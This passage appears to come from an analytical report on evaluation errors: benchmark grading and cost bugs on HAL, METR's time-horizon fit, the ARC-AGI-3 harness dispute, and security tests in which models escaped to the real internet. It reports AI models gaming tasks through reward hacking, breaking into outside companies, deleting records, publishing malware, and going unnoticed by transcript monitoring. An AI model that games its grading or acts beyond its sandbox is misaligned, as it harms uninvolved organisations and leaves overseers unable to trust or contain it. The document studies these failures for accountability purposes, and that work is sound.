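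Whether usage was doubled depended on the harness and the model's provider. Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu examined, 70 showed exactly twice the true usage and 46 showed the right amount. Across all runs with usable data, the reported cost was 36.5% too high. Doubling every figure would have left the rankings unchanged, but because only some were doubled, an agent that really cost $40 could be listed at $80 and rank behind an equally accurate one that cost $60.

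The leaderboard lists a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort under Tool-Calling, but the true figure was $74.99. Either is a believable price for running fifty tasks on an expensive model. HAL's researchers already knew about the duplicate entries that doubled the cost, because they removed them before having language models read the logs. Nobody removed them in the code for the cost column, even though the same team did both pieces of work.

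### The grader's actions in the agent's record

TAU-bench's grader determines what the database should look like after a task by resetting it and running the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. That environment keeps a list of every action taken in it, including the grader's. HAL saved this list as the agent's actions, so the record of a graded run usually contains the agent's actions followed by the grader's, with nothing to tell them apart.

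Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence of actions. Liu also reran the stored actions to check whether they produced the recorded grade. For tasks with at least two reference actions, the stored actions produced that grade in 70% of records as published and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

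This error didn't change any leaderboard score, but it affects anyone who uses the logs, which HAL released so that other researchers could study how agents behave. Someone who counts an agent's actions or trains a new model on these logs is partly counting or training on the answer key. The contamination is worst where the agent did least, so a weak agent's log looks better than it should.

### Old runs under new grading code

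The second leaderboard is for τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Its maintainers at Sierra Research occasionally improve the grading code, and they provide a command that regrades stored runs under the new version so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tried the command with four versions.

The worst failure came in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer normally takes part and has its own tools. In solo mode there is no customer, and the agent makes those tool calls itself. The command identifies a solo run by checking for one agent name, but four stored files came from a closely related agent with a different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every call to them failed. An older version of the command would have been stricter, but the maintainers had relaxed it so that old files could still be graded after a tool changed,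 which is reasonable on its own. The command now printed a warning for each failed call, carried on, and produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A fifth file, from the agent whose name the command checks for, scored exactly as before, which places the fault in the name check.

Re-grading also changed scores when the new code worked as intended. One release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The change log listed the fixes but included no warning that scores from before and after the release were no longer comparable. Re-grading four older files, with 800 runs in total, flipped 77 results, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and reversed the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

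For the banking tasks, the maintainers did give a warning, and they published the leaderboard from before and after their fixes. In the runs Liu checked, the fixes did not turn any pass into a fail, but Gemini 3 Flash still moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Although no model had changed, anyone who had picked one from the old ranking would have had good reason to revisit that choice.

### How Liu found the errors, and one that Liu made

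HAL publishes encrypted logs and a script that decrypts them. Liu used these to rebuild the benchmark's environment and repeat the recorded actions in it, without running any agents or calling any models. Liu also recomputed the HAL figures with a second, independently written program. To test the method, Liu reran the grader at the recorded end of 1,951 graded runs and got the recorded mark every time. When Liu repeated only the agent's own actions, the result matched the recorded mark in 84% of the Generalist's graded runs. In nearly all the mismatches, the recorded mark was a pass and Liu's was a fail, so 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

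For the audit, Liu had to know which runs the grader had reached, which HAL had not recorded. Liu inferred this from the third error, since the grader must have run if its actions appear in a record. In September, Liu wrongly assumed that those actions always came last. When the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, the harness adds its closing message after the grader runs, which leaves the grader's actions in the middle. Liu had therefore counted 73 graded runs as ungraded. Like the errors under audit, this one came from a reasonable assumption about one program that another program's behaviour made false. Liu posted a correction on 2 November, and the figures given here are the corrected ones.

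Two leaderboards are a small sample, and Liu doesn't estimate how common such errors are elsewhere. The argument that there are more rests on how these systems work, and it seems persuasive. For example, every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when a run is over, and every new harness has its own way of finishing. The search that found these errors also took only a few days.

### What happened after the report

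Liu reported the three HAL errors to its maintainers on 3 September 2026, and filed public notices with the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench about the faults in their code. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three errors and had added warnings to the leaderboard, dated 5 October. That was quick for a project that was winding down. HAL's team had already stopped adding new models, and in July it had archived its code, which it no longer maintains.

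As of 3 November, most of the wrong numbers were still in place. The cost pages included an explanation of the double counting, but nobody had recalculated the costs. The airline page had a warning that the Generalist's scores were a lower bound and should not be compared directly with Tool-Calling's. The logs still contained the grader's actions, with a notice that users should remove them. The maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied. A volunteer had written a fix for the name check in τ²-bench, and it was waiting for someone with the authority to accept it.

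TAU-bench's grader writes into the agent's list. Only the benchmark's maintainers can fix this for every user, and only HAL can correct its own records. HAL had confirmed the fault, but it told Liu it was following the notice filed with TAU-bench, so it was waiting for maintainers who had not answered.

### Checks a leaderboard could publish

Liu proposes printing a few extra numbers that the software already has. The simplest is the graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader. A row reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have made most readers question the score. Leaderboards rarely give such figures. Liu cites an earlier audit of 50 code repositories for training and testing agents, which found that none reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

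For costs, Liu recommends adding up only the outermost log entries and printing the ratio of the total for all entries to that sum. A ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting. To fix the contaminated records, every action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took it. Ideally, the grader would work in a separate copy of the environment and have no access to the agent's list of actions.

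To support re-grading, each score should be labeled with the version of the grading code and task data that produced it. A re-grade should list every mark it changes and stop with an error when too many of the replayed actions fail. Some projects already do part of this. When τ²-bench released version 2.0, it put older and newer results on separate pages and warned against comparing them. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on a computer's command line, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1 and published how the pass rates moved. It credits the Chinese AI company Z.AI with contributing to the fixes for 11 of them. Inspect Evals, a public collection of re-implemented benchmarks, prints its own τ²-bench scores next to the official ones. It reports a score of 0.580 for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, compared with 0.625 on the official leaderboard, and explains that it allowed one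 attempt per task instead of four and set no limit on messages. Its margin of error is large enough to account for the difference.

Liu's last proposal is to store a machine-readable list of known errors with the data. A warning on a web page doesn't reach a researcher who downloaded the logs in August.

These checks take little work, and a leaderboard's operator could add the first two without anyone else's help. But each targets a fault Liu had already found, and the next mismatch between two programs may leave the graded fraction at 100% and the cost ratio at one. Liu's method of recomputing some results from the raw logs is slower, but it doesn't require guessing the fault in advance.

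### METR's time horizons

METR handles most of its evaluation pipeline itself. Its staff assemble the tasks, pay professionals to attempt them, run the models, review the scores and do the statistics. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents the resulting time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the human.

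In the version METR used in early 2026, there were about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they ranged from one second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The steepness β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. These values give the model an 82% chance on a one-hour task, a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

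The software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Until March 2026, METR's code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise too closely, but here it made every curve flatter than the data justified. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data determine its curve well for short tasks, and a flatter curve from there reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore made the estimated horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones.

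METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It corrected the published figures on 3 March 2026, noted this in the page's log, and later explained the old and new formulas in full. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists the correction. In its explanation of the formulas, METR doesn't say who noticed the mistake or how.

The error wasn't apparent from the old numbers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published two days after the correction, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A 20% error would be hard to notice in a range that wide. But it still mattered, because the penalty raised the estimates for strong models and lowered them for weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Random errors in single estimates wouldn't do that consistently.

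Having found one mistake, METR's analyst looked for others by trying different reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because it was near the limit of what the tasks could measure:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | about 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
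| Only the tasks METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra passes shortens its horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, so it crosses 50% later than the steeper curve that is possible without them. The last row depends mostly on four public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. All of these results are inside the confidence interval, and the choice between them is partly a matter of judgement. The penalty was different because METR had no good reason to pull the steepness towards zero.

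METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can make the same kind of check. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems with more flexible curves. In these fits, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon estimate, as METR has also said.

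### When people reviewed the successes

A larger change to a METR estimate came from the grading stage. Scripts mark most of METR's tasks, so METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for signs of reward hacking in the runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which marks to change before METR calculates the horizon. For GPT-5.4, which METR added to its page on 10 April 2026, this review more than halved the first estimate of 13 hours. The regularisation mistake would have changed that estimate by two or three hours at most.

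The review puts a person between the grader and the analyst, where HAL had nobody. It is slow, and a full evaluation of about a thousand runs takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take only about a day. It also misses any shortcut that neither the software nor the staff flag, and that run still counts as a success.

By June, a model's score could depend almost entirely on how cheating was counted. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the higher figure mainly shows how often the model cheated on the long ones. METR was right to publish both numbers, since readers can see how much the score depends on the rule.

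METR has since moved further from automatic grading. In November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this as evidence on how far AI can speed up AI research. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Human judges won't pass an agent because of a name check or a missing stop signal, but they can disagree with each other, and an outsider can't rerun their grading.

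### Whether splitting the work is to blame

METR's regularisation mistake didn't involve a handoff, because METR wrote the formula, ran it and published the results itself. Something similar may have happened at Epoch AI, according to a second-hand account from the news site Aigazine. It reports that a bug in Epoch's software had been testing GPT-5 at "medium" reasoning effort under the label "high". After the fix, the two settings still had the same overall score on Epoch's index of model capabilities, so the wrong label had been easy to miss.

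Liu's four errors didn't all occur at boundaries between organisations either. The missing grades and the contaminated records arose in the connection between HAL's software and TAU-bench's. The doubled costs involved an outside logging tool, but HAL's own researchers had dealt with the duplicates elsewhere. The telecom failure happened within τ²-bench, between a command and files in the same project's storage. In all four cases, somebody wrote one piece of software without knowing exactly what another piece would do. This can happen between two companies or between two colleagues working a year apart.

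Splitting the work does make such errors harder to find by reading code. A statistician who read METR's fitting code could have spotted the penalty, because the whole mistake was in one formula. But a programmer who read only the Generalist's code, or only TAU-bench's, would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to run the two together and ask why half the grades were missing, and neither group was responsible for doing that.

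The division of work also affected the repair. METR could change its formula and replace the affected estimates at the same time. HAL confirmed its errors within five weeks, but the faulty grading trigger and the shared action list were in TAU-bench's code, and the scores they distorted were in an archive HAL no longer maintained.

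## One model, two scores: the ARC-AGI-3 result for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The same day ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had run the model under two harnesses. Both scores are correct, and neither came from a bug like those Liu found. The problem was that people repeated the higher score without naming its harness.

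ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a simple 2D game with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions loses points. Some games are public, but the scores above come from a semi-private set.

### What differed between the two setups

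OpenAI had traced the effect of the harness five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the benchmark despite having solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read through Sol's attempts and found that the official harness deleted the private reasoning Sol writes before it acts. This happened after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

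OpenAI changed two settings in its API, the interface that outside developers use to access its models. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted the change. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every API user. He saw "a potential parity issue" in companies using different settings, but was willing to accept this as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

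ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two setups the standard harness and the provider adapter, which includes OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them show the pattern, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
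|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

With the adapter, effort made little difference to Astra's score. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result under the standard harness, where effort changed the score by 45 points. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and effort, so knowing only that "GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3" isn't enough to tell which score to expect.

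### Which number led

The opening lines of the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, give Astra's score as 99.9% and don't mention a harness. A table further down lists that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote to Astra's score that it used its own API harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention there that the other two scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI knew that 7.8% was a poor guide to Sol's ability, because it had written the July post to make that point.

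ARC Prize put the numbers in the opposite order. Its launch-day announcement, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), gives 63% first and then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness". But ARC Prize also claimed that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The body of its report explains that this result was obtained with the harness, but the summary at the top and the announcement do not. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize also gave OpenAI a quotation for the launch post about "effectively reaching human parity", which doesn't mention the harness either.

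Reporters repeated the claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Astra had reached human parity on a test OpenAI did not administer, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had welcomed readers to the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI. The outlet's later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitted that it had printed 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat. Under the standard harness the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a lead of 55 points instead of 92. That is still a huge improvement in one generation, so OpenAI hardly needed the mixed comparison.

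### Five figures that changed after publication

OpenAI first published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. OpenAI said it could not disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed. Later copies of OpenAI's post show where they ended up:

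| Metric and model | First version | After republication | By 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
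| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. That could explain the changes on Terminal-Bench and HealthBench, but not Fable 5.1's ten-point fall on FrontierMath. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 solved to 32 and back to 36 without explanation.

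ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the version in the table covers 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Doubling Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% amounts to roughly one more flaw exploited. OpenAI explained the difference in two ways. It told Forlini that 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. In a footnote to the launch post, it called 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and said Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Both explanations could be true, but a reader can't tell from them which figure describes the model on sale.

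Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions until the scores improve. The table is weak evidence for that. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score shrank Astra's lead, the HealthBench changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI reversed most of the changes that favored Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that settings often shift in the last days before a launch. The lack of explanations is a stronger complaint. Reuel and Hardy noted that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

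### The case for each harness

In defense of the adapter, OpenAI says it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, both keep that reasoning. A test that deletes that reasoning measures the model under conditions few customers will encounter. The two settings weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can turn them on.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game but lets the model choose what to write in its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. This is reasonable to test, but the human testers who set the baseline could remember their thinking from the previous move. The adapter is closer to human testing conditions in that respect.

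The effect also appears outside puzzle games. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and a widely used generic one. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. It warns that customising harnesses for each model risks tuning them to the test.

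By November, several companies had results under both of ARC Prize's harnesses. The newer models' standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the harness was presumably the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
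| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |

GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 with the adapter but loses to it by 11 points without the adapter. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models, which is a practical reason to keep the standard harness. But the standard harness also lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Fable 5.2's score drops less either because it keeps better notes, which ARC Prize would count as a real ability, or because the interface happens to suit the way Anthropic trained it, and the scores can't show which.

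### The launch against OpenAI's own playbook

OpenAI argues in its May 2026 playbook that the choice of harness should depend on the claim being made. To show what a system can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. To show that one system beats another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen beforehand. To show that safeguards hold, the evaluator should use the strongest attack a relevant adversary could mount.

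Astra's 99.9% score does fairly well as a claim about what the system can do. OpenAI named the harness and explained why it used it, though only in a footnote. The company left out the cost and effort level, which the playbook covers and ARC Prize published.

The same number doesn't meet the playbook's standard for a comparison with Sol and Opus 5. Under the playbook, evaluators may compare differently tuned systems but should label the comparisons as such, and OpenAI's table has no such label. OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside evaluators, not for its own announcements, but it followed the principle elsewhere in the same post. When it compared how often different companies' models misbehaved while operating a computer, it ran them all in one generic harness and said this was "for a fair comparison".

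Testing Sol with the same adapter would have solved the problem. The playbook praises METR for a similar step. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. ARC Prize's adapter runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $24,000 each, so a run for Sol would have been a small expense for OpenAI. If the adapter had tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, as it did on the public ones, the table would have shown Sol at a little over 20%.

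### The precedent of o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. When it demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 and measured about 10%.

Epoch AI offered several possible reasons for the 15-point difference. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power per problem, and the two tests covered different selections of FrontierMath problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one in the demonstration. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each factor contributed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had mentioned during the demonstration that the result needed aggressive computing settings, but people remembered the 25% figure, and many expected the model they could use to match it.

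Astra's two scores were easier to reconcile because ARC Prize ran both tests itself and published both results on launch day. A reader could find the reason for the difference within hours. With o3, four months passed before an outside test revealed a discrepancy.

### What has to travel with a score

According to Forlini, separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and report them to a central team, which publishes them. The information they send with each score isn't public. If the central team received only "ARC-AGI-3: 99.9%" and "ARC-AGI-3: 7.8%", it would have had no reason to put them in separate rows.

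The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%. The later change to 99.9% looked like another unexplained improvement, and OpenAI called it normal verification. ARC Prize's table suggests that the two scores came from different effort levels, since it lists the adapter's score as 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's stated rule for the post was to print the best score at any effort level. Printing the effort level beside each score would have made the reason for the change clear.

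OpenAI's playbook lists most of what a report should contain: the claim, the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, harness and safeguards, the budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. The Astra launch suggests that a report should also state who ran the test and how they chose this result from several runs. Chen proposes that companies also report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. For Astra, the essentials would fit on one line: "99.9%, semi-private games, provider adapter, high effort, best of six effort levels, $18,817, run by ARC Prize".

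Those details also have to appear in each later summary. In September, ARC Prize promised to show both harnesses on its leaderboard, with clear labels. On 22 November, the separate summary table on its *Results* page still had a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which listed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming the harness for either.

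## Security tests that reached real systems: Irregular's clients and the UK AI Security Institute

In a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The test machines could reach the internet, but this detail was left out, just as the name of the harness was left out when news of GPT-6 Astra's higher score spread. All four developers used the same contractor, Irregular, which builds simulated networks and tests unreleased models on them.

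The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model reads a fictional scenario, then has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers want to know how much a model could help an attacker, so they turn off the filters that block hacking in the public product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

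### Seven runs that nobody noticed

Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the mismatch until late July. By then Claude had broken into real systems in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

The first known incident dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model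 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details missing from the July account.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

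None of the victims Anthropic had reached before publishing had noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had found three of the four incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

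### Who was answerable for what

The two companies' accounts allow a fairly complete map of the stages, at least for the Anthropic runs:

| Part of the test | Owner | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anthropic | It denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Network | Irregular | A path to the internet was open |
| Names of fictional targets | Irregular's engineers | One name matched a real website |
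| Live monitoring | Apparently nobody | Runs continued for hours after leaving the simulation |
| Transcript review | Both companies, with no stated division of the work | Neither noticed the intrusions |
| Checking the prompt against the network | Nobody | The two contradicted each other |

The last row shows the accountability gap. Anthropic was responsible for a sentence about the network, and Irregular was responsible for the network itself. The two did not match, much as separate files in ScienceAgentBench gave different names for a drug. Anyone who had tried to open a public web page from a test machine before the first run would have found the contradiction in seconds.

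Anthropic describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" between the companies and a "misconfiguration", which imply different answers about who was responsible. If both companies wanted the network closed and somebody at Irregular chose a wrong setting, the mistake was Irregular's. If Irregular thought this kind of test was supposed to have internet access, the mistake happened at the handoff, and Anthropic shares responsibility for it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports parts of both explanations. It calls the access unintentional, but it also explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. Neither company has published the instructions they exchanged, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

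Reading transcripts, which works well for common scoring faults, was a weak check here because the intrusions were so rare. Anthropic found six of them among the 141,006 runs in its first review. Somebody who read a random 1% of those runs, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more than half the time. The network path was open whatever the model did, so testing the connection would have taken less effort and been far more likely to find the problem.

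Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations. Single runs took up to 34 hours, so a reviewer who waited for them to finish would have had little time left to review the results.

In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The contractor's machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so they probably looked like a low risk to anyone whose job was to protect Anthropic. The people at risk were outside the company, and no team seems to have been responsible for protecting them.

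### One environment, four developers

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. One of them broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found credentials and used them on that site.

Meta's case followed on 5 August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach and attributed it to an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

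Google was the last to come forward. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini got into three companies' servers in May during an Irregular test, reportedly without retrieving any information. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the access to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Google had known since July but confirmed the intrusions only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to a Journal passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, Google's reasons were that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that a company was real.

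Those are good reasons to think better of Gemini, but they do little to justify keeping quiet about the test environment. The open network was the same kind of fault however the model behaved after finding it, and disclosing Google's three cases would have helped outsiders judge how far the problem extended.

Four competing developers had the same blind spot because each relied on Irregular for the state of the network and could see only its own transcripts. Only Irregular could compare results across clients, yet it learned of the fault from one of them. The information then reached OpenAI within two days, which is a point in favour of a shared contractor, since separate contractors would have had no reason to suspect that they had the same problem.

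### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic's large July review covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent to search them quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access, including the January incident. Staff came across this set in August while assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

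Choosing which runs to search based on a belief about internet access was risky, because a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. The large figure of 141,006 transcripts may also have given readers of the July report too much confidence, since they had no way to know how many relevant transcripts had been left out of that count.

METR's request seems to have helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic needed only a collection of likely transcripts to search for intrusions, but before staff could give the evidence to an outsider, they had to work out what the full collection was, and in doing so they found the gap.

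Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. They included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, as well as material from training and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

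This method was much better because it searched the records themselves for evidence of access and didn't depend on anyone's memory of how a test was set up. Finding all four known incidents was a fair test of the search, but an easy one, since Anthropic had already found each of them by other means. The remaining worry is that Claude did the second stage, and a model reviewing a transcript may accept the same bad argument as the model in it. Anthropic's later experiments found a case of this.

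### Why Anthropic revised its first judgement

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. The prompt had told Claude that there was no internet access, the task was to attack something, and in its written reasoning, Claude kept describing the systems it encountered as part of a simulation. An honest mistake therefore seemed to explain most of what Claude did.

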